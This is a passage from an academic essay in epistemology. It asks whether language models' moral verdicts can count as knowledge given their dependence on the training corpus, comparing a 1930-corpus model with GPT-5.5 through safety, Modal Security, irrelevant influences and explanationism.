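The calculation also depends on both models' verdicts being about the same proposition. One model's verdict on married women's paid work might concern the jobs and households of 1930, and the other's those of 2026. Both verdicts could then be true, just as whether you should leave your door unlocked can depend on the street. Talkie's completion about interracial marriage, "unsuccessful", may not be a moral verdict.

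The figure also doesn't apply to moral questions in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose acts that people dispute. The five recent models that Madur tested agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios. If 15 of the other 21 split four to one and 6 split three to two, as Madur's averages imply, then at most 473 of the 500 verdicts (95%) can be true. This is also only an upper limit, since all five models could be wrong about the 79 scenarios on which they agreed.

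Two further assumptions need more discussion: that both models used one method, and that moral truth is the same for both.

### Which method the training used

If we describe the method as "learning from whatever text is available", talkie and GPT-5.5 both used it, as would a model trained on 13th-century sermons. That method has produced opposite verdicts on most of the twelve acts. If we describe it as "learning from this corpus", the two models used different methods, and talkie's mistakes can't count against GPT-5.5. Little besides the random seed can then vary, so almost any true verdict that stays the same when the seed changes will be safe.

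If we describe the method narrowly, a true belief can count as safe however lucky the upbringing that produced it. Suppose there are a hundred isolated villages, each with its own view of how to treat strangers, and only one is right. A newborn child is assigned to a village by lot, and it happens to be that one. If the child's method is "learning from the people of this village", the child's belief is safe, because these people would have taught the same thing in every nearby case, even though the child had only one chance in a hundred of learning the truth.

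The broad description has the opposite fault and rules out too much knowledge. "Reading whatever is to hand" covers both encyclopedias and satirical websites, but nobody thinks the existence of satirical websites prevents us from learning the capital of Germany from an encyclopedia.

A description in between might be "training on the web as a company in the 2020s would collect it". This allows the seed, the filter and perhaps the company to vary, but not the century. It seems reasonable and is close to how an engineer would describe the work, but it also favors the verdicts that most readers of this report already trust. Someone in 1930 could have proposed "learning from the respectable press of our day" just as confidently.

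The village example suggests a better way to choose. The child is lucky because nothing about the lottery favoured the right village. If a guardian had picked the village because its people were good judges of how to treat strangers, there would be little luck involved. So it matters why a model was trained on its particular corpus. Talkie's corpus ends in 1930 because of American copyright law, and text gets into large web collections mostly because somebody published it and a program could download it. Neither reason has much to do with whether the authors were good judges of right and wrong.

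Williamson's version of safety makes the choice of description less important. Piller (2017) quotes it in *Beware of Safety* as requiring that a person who knows something also be right in close cases about close propositions on a close basis. The basis need not be identical, so we don't have to find the single correct description of the method. But we now have to judge which cases, propositions and bases count as close. Clarke-Doane and Baras think that any serious theory of knowledge will face some version of this problem. If so, it gives no special reason to doubt models.

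### Errors on similar questions

Because of the requirement about close propositions, a verdict can be unsafe even without any change of corpus. The diner with the faulty rule would get 20% of $9.98 right every time, but the belief is unsafe because the rule fails on other bills. Suppose a model condemns slavery after every nearby training run, but approves of holding people in bondage until they repay a debt. If debt bondage is wrong, then the training that produced the true verdict also produced a false one on a very similar question, which makes the verdict on slavery unsafe in roughly the same way as the diner's belief.

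This kind of error is easy to look for. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports verdicts on nearly 30,000 altered versions of 2,939 original quarrels. If an alteration leaves every morally relevant fact in place and the verdict still flips, one of the two verdicts must be false. We can know this without deciding which one is false, but we do have to decide which facts are morally relevant.

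It is less clear which propositions count as similar enough. Clarke-Doane and Baras say that they have no helpful account of this, and they read Williamson as denying that there is an informative one. If all questions about how to treat people are similar, a single mistake makes every verdict unsafe, and humans have no moral knowledge either. If only rewordings of the same question are similar, the diner's belief becomes safe, because a different bill is a different sum. The right standard lies somewhere in the wide range between these.

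### Stable verdicts and safe ones

A verdict is stable if nearly all nearby training runs would repeat it. Researchers can measure stability, at least in principle, but it doesn't guarantee safety. On a basic moral question, where the truth couldn't have been different, a safe verdict must also be true. A model trained on the American press of 1930 might have condemned interracial marriage whatever the seed, filter or choice of newspapers, and its verdict would have been stable but false.

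Suppose researchers retrain a model many times with small changes, and 2% of the runs reverse its verdict. The method is wrong 2% of the time if the usual verdict is true and 98% of the time if it is false, but the experiment's result is the same either way.

Experiments can show that a verdict is unsafe without relying on moral philosophy. If half of the nearby training runs produce the verdict that an act is wrong and half produce the verdict that it isn't, then half of those verdicts are false, whichever half it is. Showing that a verdict is safe also requires the moral claim that it is true.

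Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, make this point about people. Dan believes that promises create obligations, and wants to show that this belief is safe. He can argue that promises create obligations in all nearby situations, and that evolution has disposed people to think so in all of them. The second premise is about psychology and biology, but the first is a slightly more general version of the belief he set out to defend. Korman and Locke know of no plausible way to justify believing that a moral belief is safe without relying on moral beliefs. For a model, we can replace the premise about evolution with the results of retraining, but we still need the premise about promises.

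Clarke-Doane points out that explanations of why our eyesight is reliable have the same dependence, since they assume that many of the things we seem to see are really there. But hardly anyone disputes that the tables and trees exist, whereas people do dispute the verdicts on most of the twelve acts.

### Whether people were bound to write what they wrote

Clarke-Doane has used the same two ingredients, fixed truths and stable beliefs, to argue that some human moral beliefs may well be safe:

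1. Suppose that our core moral beliefs are true, for example that killing our children is not good.
2. The basic moral truths are necessary, so they could not easily have been different.
3. Evolution all but bound us to have these beliefs, because creatures who thought it good to kill their offspring would have left fewer descendants.
4. So we could not easily have had false beliefs on these questions.

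The third step comes from Sharon Street and other critics of moral realism, who say that we would have held these beliefs whether or not they were true. Clarke-Doane replies that if so, we could not easily have held different ones, which is what safety requires. In *Debunking Arguments*, he adds that his point is only that an evolutionary explanation of our beliefs gives us no reason to think we could easily have believed otherwise. He doesn't claim that we were in fact bound to believe as we do.

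Charles Darwin imagined a case that seems to count against the third step, but it is probably too remote to affect safety. If people had grown up in the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, argues more generally that our moral outlook reflects arbitrary turns in our evolutionary history, as a whale's horizontal tail does. But a trait can be arbitrary even if it could not easily have been different. Whales might have evolved vertical tails, like those of fish, yet no whale alive today could easily have been born with one.

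For language models, the third step has to be that people could not easily have written a corpus that would have led to a different verdict. This is plausible for the core beliefs, because human authors share a biology and societies almost never condemn helping family or returning favours. A model is also better placed than a person in one respect. A child could easily have had different parents or a different teacher, but a corpus written by many millions of people hardly changes if we swap a few thousand of them for others.

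A model also goes through stages that a child doesn't. Its developer can tune it on examples that praise what almost everyone who wrote its training text condemned, and evolution sets no limit on that. Most developers don't want to do this, so it could not very easily have happened to the core verdicts. It could much more easily have happened to verdicts on which a company might want its model to sound neutral or to please a government.

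The argument doesn't extend to most of the twelve disputed acts. Evolution didn't make any particular view on police permits for guns inevitable, and Clarke-Doane himself says that showing our core moral beliefs to be safe falls far short of showing that moral beliefs in general are. Verdicts on contraception or interracial marriage depend on more recent history, and historians disagree about how easily that history could have gone differently. If opinion turned against slavery mainly because wage labour became a workable alternative, as Pleasants argued, then any society with a similar economy would probably have written similar things. If it turned because a few campaigners were unusually persuasive, the training text could much more easily have been different.

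### If neither model is wrong

A relativist would reject the argument's first step. If "wrong" in a model's verdict means only "wrong by the standards of the people who wrote its corpus", talkie's and GPT-5.5's verdicts don't conflict, and all 24 can be true. A different corpus would have changed the verdicts, but it would also have changed the standards that make them true, so every verdict could depend on the corpus and still be safe.

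Some philosophers of mathematics have proposed something similar. Mark Balaguer holds that every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects, so if mathematicians had adopted other axioms, their beliefs would have been true of other objects. Smith argues in *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics* that even in mathematics, there are obstacles to moving from the claim that almost any consistent theory is true to the conclusion that our beliefs are safe.

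Models can misstate the moral standards of the people who wrote their training text. Talkie's verdicts matched the majority in the oldest available poll on only five of eight acts. If majority opinion decided what was wrong in 1930, and those later polls are a fair guide to it, then three of the eight verdicts were false even by the relativist's standard. A relativist could reply that the printed text, not the public, sets the standard. But the closer the standard comes to "whatever a model trained on this text would answer", the less it means to call the model's answer true.

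Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, describes a different limit. Mathematicians don't need to argue about whether a line has exactly one parallel through a given point, because it does in one geometry and doesn't in another. But a registrar with a couple at the desk must either marry them or turn them away, and it doesn't help to learn that turning them away is right by the standards of 1930 and wrong by those of 2026. Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions, unlike mathematical ones, demand a single answer, but he thinks this is because they are not questions about facts. If he is right, answers to them are neither true nor false, and safety doesn't apply to them.

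The relativist can say that the registrar may choose one set of standards without believing it is the only correct one. That is fair, but the registrar would then need a reason to consult GPT-5.5 instead of talkie. The reason could no longer be that GPT-5.5's verdicts are true, because on the relativist's view talkie's are true as well.

### Objections to safety as a condition on knowledge

Concluding that an unsafe verdict isn't knowledge assumes that knowledge requires safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Williamson, Pritchard and Sosa as the foremost defenders of that requirement, but Sosa has since given safety a smaller part in his theory. Williamson doesn't regard safety as an independent test. Piller quotes him as saying that someone with no idea of what knowledge is could not work out whether safety obtained. On that view, we have to judge how close talkie's corpus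 is to GPT-5.5's at the same time as we judge whether GPT-5.5 could know anything, rather than measuring the closeness first and deducing the answer about knowledge from it.

Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, argues that knowledge doesn't require safety. In Guindon's example, Efe owns a gallery with red walls. She plans to paint them white and light them with red lamps for Fahim's birthday party, but the shop sells her blue paint by mistake, so she leaves the walls red and the lamps off. Fahim arrives and believes that the walls are red because they look red. He could very easily have been looking at white walls under red light, and he would then have falsely believed that they were red. Guindon thinks it obvious that Fahim still knows the colour of the walls.

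Guindon supports this with a comparison. Danny runs into a smoke-filled building to rescue the dog she is looking after. Her elderly neighbours happen to be out for the day. Had they been at home, she would still have gone in for the dog, and that would have been wrong. She still deserves credit for what she did, even though she could easily have acted wrongly. Guindon argues that a true belief can likewise be knowledge even if it could easily have been false, as long as the success comes from the person's ability.

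If Guindon is right, a model's verdict can be knowledge even if its training almost produced the opposite one, provided the verdict comes from an ability to judge such questions. For example, the company might have almost bought an archive of old sermons that would have reversed the verdict. But a verdict that the model merely repeats from its corpus wouldn't be knowledge, even if no other corpus had ever been available. Retraining on other text is a poor way to tell the two kinds of verdict apart, because the result may be the same for both.

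Piller objects to the safety condition because, when we want the truth, we want to be safe from error. We achieve this by being able to tell the relevant cases apart, so that we get the right answer whatever it is. Just as people who want comfortable shoes look for shoes that fit their feet, people who want the truth look for beliefs that fit the world. The safety condition instead starts with a belief someone already holds and requires that the world would go on fitting it. But caring about the truth gives someone who expects a war to continue no reason to hope that this belief stays true.

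For models, this would mean asking whether the training produces models that can distinguish harmful practices from harmless ones, rather than whether one verdict would survive other training runs. Researchers could test for this ability in a single model, using pairs of cases that look alike but differ in one important respect, such as a marriage that one partner was forced into and one that only the neighbours object to. They would first have to decide which differences are morally important, so this test needs a moral premise too.

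## Whether learning of corpus dependence is a reason to doubt a verdict

A verdict can fall short of knowledge even when nobody has a reason to give it up. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a mad scientist who rolls a die and will put your brain in a vat unless it lands on six. It lands on six, and you learn all this afterwards. Your belief that you have hands could easily have been false, so it is plausibly unsafe, but it would be silly to start doubting it now. You can also have a reason to doubt a source that is in fact reliable. If a colleague you trust tells you, wrongly, that your thermometer is broken, you should stop relying on its readings until you have checked it.

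Evidence can count against a belief in two ways. In another of Clarke-Doane and Baras's examples, witnesses say they saw someone commit a robbery in Tiberias. The accused might show that he was in Sepphoris at the time, which is evidence that their story is false. Or he might show that the witnesses were in Sepphoris, which leaves the judge with no reason to think him guilty but no proof of his innocence. Philosophers call this second kind undermining evidence, because it removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Learning that other books would have led a model to the opposite verdict on spanking tells you nothing directly about spanking, so if it is a reason to doubt the verdict, it is probably an undermining one.

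Either the model or a person relying on it might have reason to doubt the verdict. A model may well give a more hesitant answer after a user tells it about talkie-1930, but that response also comes from its training, and it is unclear whether the model has any belief to give up. The user's position is easier to assess and depends on why the user holds the view. Someone who already thought spanking was wrong loses only the support that the model added, while someone who believed it only because of the model's verdict could lose all support for the belief. A user who found the model's arguments convincing can judge them on their merits, although the corpus also affects which arguments the model produces and omits.

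### Oxford, Harvard and irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, more or less on a whim. He came to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation tended to accept this distinction if they had studied at Oxford and reject it if they had studied at Harvard, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he seemed to hold his view because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think it correct.

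Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor an irrelevant influence on a belief if it helped produce the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. All our beliefs have such influences, so they can't all be grounds for doubt, but it would be equally wrong to ignore them all. Ronald Dworkin suggested that someone with good reasons for a belief can count themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova replies that by this standard, people could keep believing that Portland is the capital of Maine after learning that a hypnotist had planted the belief.

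Vavova imagines an experiment to separate harmless influences from worrying ones. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and conclude that the therapy works. The researchers then tell you that half of the participants saw a video with hidden cues that led them to misread the data in favour of the therapy. They can't tell you which half you were in. You shouldn't reply, "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I was in the other half." The researchers could reason that way about you, because they have no evidence that anyone gave them hidden cues, but you have learned that there is a 50% chance that you were given them.

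Vavova's principle is that you must revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. Cohen thought that Harvard trained philosophers just as well as Oxford, and one of the two groups had to be wrong, so he had reason to think that the mistake could be his. If Harvard's leading critic of the distinction had been charismatic and Oxford's leading defender dull, Cohen could have suspected that Harvard's students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charisma, and he could have kept his view.

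Suppose a user learns that a model trained elsewhere would have given the opposite verdict on spanking. By Vavova's principle, she should set aside the verdict and its supporting arguments and ask whether the other model was as well placed to judge. If the two models were trained on much the same web pages, filtered slightly differently by two companies, she probably has no reason to prefer either and should become less confident. If the other model is talkie, she has reason to trust it less because its training text predates most of the research on how spanking affects children. That reason doesn't assume that spanking is wrong.

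She might also argue, without assuming anything about spanking, that people who were so wrong about race are poor judges of other moral questions. But she probably learned her opinions about race and spanking from the same culture, so whoever doubts one may doubt the other. Her culture may also affect how she judges the evidence. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research suggesting that people's cultural background drives their attitudes to contested scientific issues such as global warming.

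If she set aside everything her culture had taught her, she might have nothing left to judge either model by. In that case Vavova's principle doesn't tell her to revise, because she has no independent reason to think she is wrong. A stricter principle would tell her to revise unless she had independent reason to think she was right. Vavova reports that White, in *You just believe that because*, distrusts this requirement because it leads to a very general scepticism. Applied to a model, the stricter principle would mean trusting none of its moral verdicts until somebody had confirmed its moral reliability without using any moral beliefs, and nobody knows how to do that.

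The user could try to avoid the problem by saying that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one reasonable conclusion. Perhaps both models' verdicts are reasonable, as two jurors' can be when they disagree. Vavova answers that even then, an irrelevant influence may have led someone to violate their own standards. Suppose the user finds that her model applies a rule against hitting people except when the prompt uses the word "discipline". She then has reason to distrust its verdicts on spanking, even if she thinks reasonable people can disagree about spanking.

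### Whether the real worry is disagreement

Cohen's discovery also revealed that intelligent, well-informed people disagreed with him. According to Vavova, White thinks this disagreement explains whatever reason for doubt the discovery gives him. White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students there would reject the distinction. Cohen should still worry, but White thinks this is because able people who heard a strong case against it would disagree with him, even though no such people exist.

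Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a similar view. He argues that if our unease about beliefs that depend on arbitrary features of our background gives us reason to revise them, disagreement explains why. He considers the difficulties that some of these cases seem to involve no disagreement and that the view may make our knowledge of our background's influence irrelevant. He argues that his view can accommodate both.

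Vavova objects that people may have reason to worry even when nobody disagrees, as they would if a dictator had brainwashed everyone. Disagreement can also arise without any suspicious influence, as when two people add up a bill and one makes a mistake. Vavova concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influences are both evidence of error, and that neither can be reduced to the other.

If White and Mogensen are right, the user has in effect learned of a dissenting opinion. How much it should affect her depends on how reliable the dissenter is. Suppose she was undecided about spanking, and her own model gives the right verdict on such questions 90% of the time, whichever verdict is right. After hearing that spanking is wrong, she should be 90% confident. She then learns that another model, which is right a proportion r of the time and makes its mistakes independently, would say the opposite.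 Her new odds that spanking is wrong are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × ((1 − r) ÷ r).

If the other model is also right 90% of the time, her confidence returns to 50%. It falls to 69% if the other model is right 80% of the time and to 86% if it is right 60% of the time. At 50%, the other model is no better than chance and her confidence doesn't change. If the other model is usually wrong, its dissent should make her slightly more confident. Nobody knows these proportions for moral questions, and she would have to estimate them without assuming that spanking is wrong. The calculation still shows why she learns so little just from knowing that some corpus would have reversed the verdict, since somebody could write a corpus to reverse almost any verdict.

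The dictator case also applies to models. If every company trained on nearly the same text and tuned its assistant in nearly the same way, a user could consult five assistants and find no disagreement. Mogensen could reply that the dissent is missing only for arbitrary reasons, and that the user should consider the verdict a differently trained model would produce. Vavova agrees that such missing dissent can be evidence of error, but thinks the underlying worry is that the belief may have been formed by an unreliable process.

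### Modal Security and the pill

Clarke-Doane and Baras propose a principle called Modal Security, which says that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or reason to doubt that it is safe. They argue that undermining evidence must show that a belief lacks some important feature, and that sensitivity and safety are among the most important features a belief can have besides truth. The principle also fits clear cases, such as learning that your belief came from a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either some claim or its opposite. You should then stop trusting the belief, and Modal Security allows this because you could easily have formed the opposite one.

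Clarke-Doane and Baras use Modal Security to resist arguments that evolution debunks morality. According to these arguments, evolution explains why we have our moral beliefs without assuming that any of them is true, and learning this should lead us to give them up. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that such an explanation gives us no reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe or sensitive. So if Modal Security is true, the explanation doesn't undermine those beliefs.

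They add an important qualification in a note. If the true explanation of our moral beliefs could easily have been different, that readily gives us a reason to think the beliefs could have been different too. Corpus dependence can supply this reason. A user who learns that a verdict would have flipped if an engineer had picked another dataset learns how easily it could have been different. Her position is much like that of someone who took the pill. She learns much less about this from talkie, because its corpus is a much more remote possibility.

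Evidence can meet this test without undermining the verdict, because Modal Security states only a necessary condition for undermining. In the example about your hands, you learn that your belief could easily have been false, but you also know that the die landed on six. Similarly, suppose a developer almost used a bad dataset, but found its errors and discarded it. The verdict could easily have been wrong, but a user who knows the whole story has little reason to doubt it. The user would have good reason to doubt it if she learned instead that the developer had tossed a coin to choose between two datasets, with no idea which was better.

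An expert's testimony can also give people reason to doubt a sound belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a philosophy student, Morris, who gives up his moral beliefs after reading a book on evolution and morality by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Even if Joyce's argument fails, Morris may have reason to doubt his beliefs because an expert has claimed that moral beliefs are insensitive. Similarly, a respected researcher's statement that chatbots' moral verdicts are unreliable gives users some reason for doubt, even if the researcher inferred it only from corpus dependence.

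### Too strong or too weak

Korman and Locke argue that Modal Security faces a dilemma, because "reason to doubt" that a belief is secure (both safe and sensitive) can mean two things. On the strong reading, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to think that the belief is not secure. On the weak reading, the evidence need only leave us without justification for thinking that the belief is secure.

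The strong reading would block the evolutionary argument, but it gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. Korman and Locke develop an example that Clarke-Doane and Baras had raised themselves. Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects. She doesn't know whether to trust him, so she asks Ben, who vouches for him. Then Cas, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should drop the belief about worms, even though she has only lost her reason to think it is secure. She has no evidence that Abe is unreliable, so she has no reason to think the belief isn't secure.

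Many people who use chatbots are in Wanda's position. A user might trust a model's moral advice because a testing firm certified the model, then discover that the firm never ran any tests. The user would lose her reason for relying on the model, even though she had learned nothing about its corpus.

The weak reading of Modal Security handles Wanda's case and the pill, but Korman and Locke argue that it doesn't block the evolutionary argument, because anything that undermines our moral beliefs also undermines our belief that they are safe. To show that his belief about promises was safe, Dan had to assume that promises create obligations in all nearby situations. If learning about evolution undermines moral beliefs, it undermines that assumption too. Dan then has no justification for thinking that his belief is safe, and a user has none for thinking that a model's verdict on promises is safe.

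Under Clarke-Doane and Baras's official formula, evidence can undermine a belief either by giving a direct reason to doubt that the belief is secure or by undermining the further belief that it is secure. Korman and Locke reply that the second option fails to block the same argument. They also try several versions between the strong and the weak. One requires evidence against the belief that the original belief is secure, or against the belief that this further belief is secure, and so on. That works for Wanda if she has all of these beliefs, but normal people don't, and they should still stop trusting Abe. Korman and Locke conclude that nobody has yet found a version that fits the clear cases and also blocks the evolutionary argument.

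This helps the debunkers less than it might seem, because the weak principle allows them to say that evolution undermines our moral beliefs but gives nobody else a reason to agree.

### Whether the moral facts explain the verdict

We have to look to explanationism for such a reason. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, say that we have reason to doubt a belief once we accept that the facts it is about neither explain it nor are explained by it. For example, someone who believes a fortune-telling ball's answers about who has a crush on them should stop believing those answers on learning that the ball is just a toy. In Korman and Locke's view, learning this is itself a reason for doubt, whatever it also shows about the belief's safety or sensitivity.

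They support this with the case of Jack, who believes that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, because some Martians told him so. He later learns that the Martians had done no physics and just liked the sound of the word "proton". A deep law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. Protons do cause the streaks, and given the laws of physics, they would in any situation that could easily have arisen, so Jack could not easily have been wrong. Korman and Locke think he should still give up the belief, because his reasons for it have nothing to do with what causes the streaks.

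Similarly, suppose a company trains its assistant to condemn spanking only because its lawyers fear lawsuits, and that any company in its place would do the same. If spanking is wrong, the assistant's verdict could not easily have been false. But most users who learned about the lawyers' role would stop treating the verdict as evidence about whether spanking is wrong.

If explanationists are right, whether moral facts help explain a verdict matters more than whether the verdict depends on the corpus. A model's answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany depends on its corpus, but people wrote that Berlin is the capital because it is. Corpus dependence could be just as harmless for a moral verdict if moral facts help explain what people write, as they might if moral truths are truths about what enhances cooperation. If moral facts explain nothing, there is reason to doubt every moral verdict,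 even one that would be the same on every corpus. Korman and Locke conclude that moral realists need an account on which moral facts explain our moral beliefs, not that the debunkers win.

Their requirement is hard to state exactly. If you see a fire in the fireplace, you can reasonably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, although the smoke doesn't explain your belief. They therefore suggest requiring only a connection with some facts in the same domain, such as the smoke you have seen coming from chimneys before. But it isn't clear what counts as a domain. If the belief that the sun will set in the west is partly about the future, no fact about the future explains it, and we would have to give it up under this requirement.

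Clarke-Doane and Baras think that explanationists draw the wrong lesson from ordinary examples. If you learn that you hallucinated a glass of water, you should stop believing that it is there, but they say this is because beliefs formed without any connection to the facts are usually unreliable. For truths that have no effects, connection and reliability need not go together. Any explanation of anything implies every truth of logic, so on one understanding of connection, a belief in a logical truth is always connected to that truth. Yet the belief is still worthless if it came from an authority who tossed a coin. Clarke-Doane and Baras would rather have a safe and sensitive belief with no connection to the truth than a connected belief that was neither safe nor sensitive.

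Clarke-Doane and Baras could also say that Jack's belief isn't safe. If his method is "believing Martians who pick words by their sound", it would give him false beliefs about many similar questions. They reply this way to another case, about a computer that always names prime numbers but turns out to produce them at random. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on how we describe the method. They admit that some description of the method will always make our moral beliefs unsafe, and that another will make them safe if they are true.

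Clarke-Doane has also asked how evidence could oblige us to give up a belief without undermining our judgment that the belief was bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that the evidence does undermine that judgment, because we can no longer rely on the moral beliefs that supported it. On their view, the evidence gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are unsafe, but it leaves us unable to tell whether they are.

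### One verdict under three accounts

Suppose a user believes that spanking is wrong, and believes it only because an assistant told her so. The table shows how she should respond to three discoveries according to Vavova's principle, the strong reading of Modal Security, and explanationism.

| What she learns | Independent reason to suspect error | Modal Security | Explanationism |
|---|---|---|---|
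| Half of the retrained copies, which differ only in random seed, call spanking acceptable | Doubt | Permits doubt | Doubt, because the seed explains the verdict |
| Talkie-1930 called it justifiable | Doubt only if the authors of 1930 seem as well placed to judge | Little room for doubt, because that corpus is remote | Depends on whether moral facts explain what people write now |
| Moral facts explain nothing that anyone wrote, but every nearby training run repeats the verdict | Probably no doubt | No doubt | Doubt |

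The accounts agree about the random seed, and this is also the discovery that researchers could make most directly.

Vavova and explanationists disagree about talkie partly because they use the same evidence differently. For Vavova, later research on children gives the user a reason to think that people writing in 1930 were worse placed to judge. For an explanationist, the research matters if it is the reason people now write differently, because facts about harm then explain part of the verdict. Neither use of the research supports the principle that it is wrong to harm children in order to correct them, so the moral part of the verdict remains open to doubt.

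In the third case, Vavova's principle probably gives the user no reason to revise, because once she sets aside every moral belief that might have the same fault, she can't tell whether the authors went wrong. Modal Security on its strong reading rules out doubt because nothing suggests that the verdict could easily have been false. Explanationists say she should give up the verdict anyway, just as Jack should give up his belief about protons. Retraining could not settle this, since both sides already accept that the verdict is stable. If the explanationists are right, consulting her conscience instead of the assistant won't solve the problem, because moral facts would play no part in explaining her conscience either.
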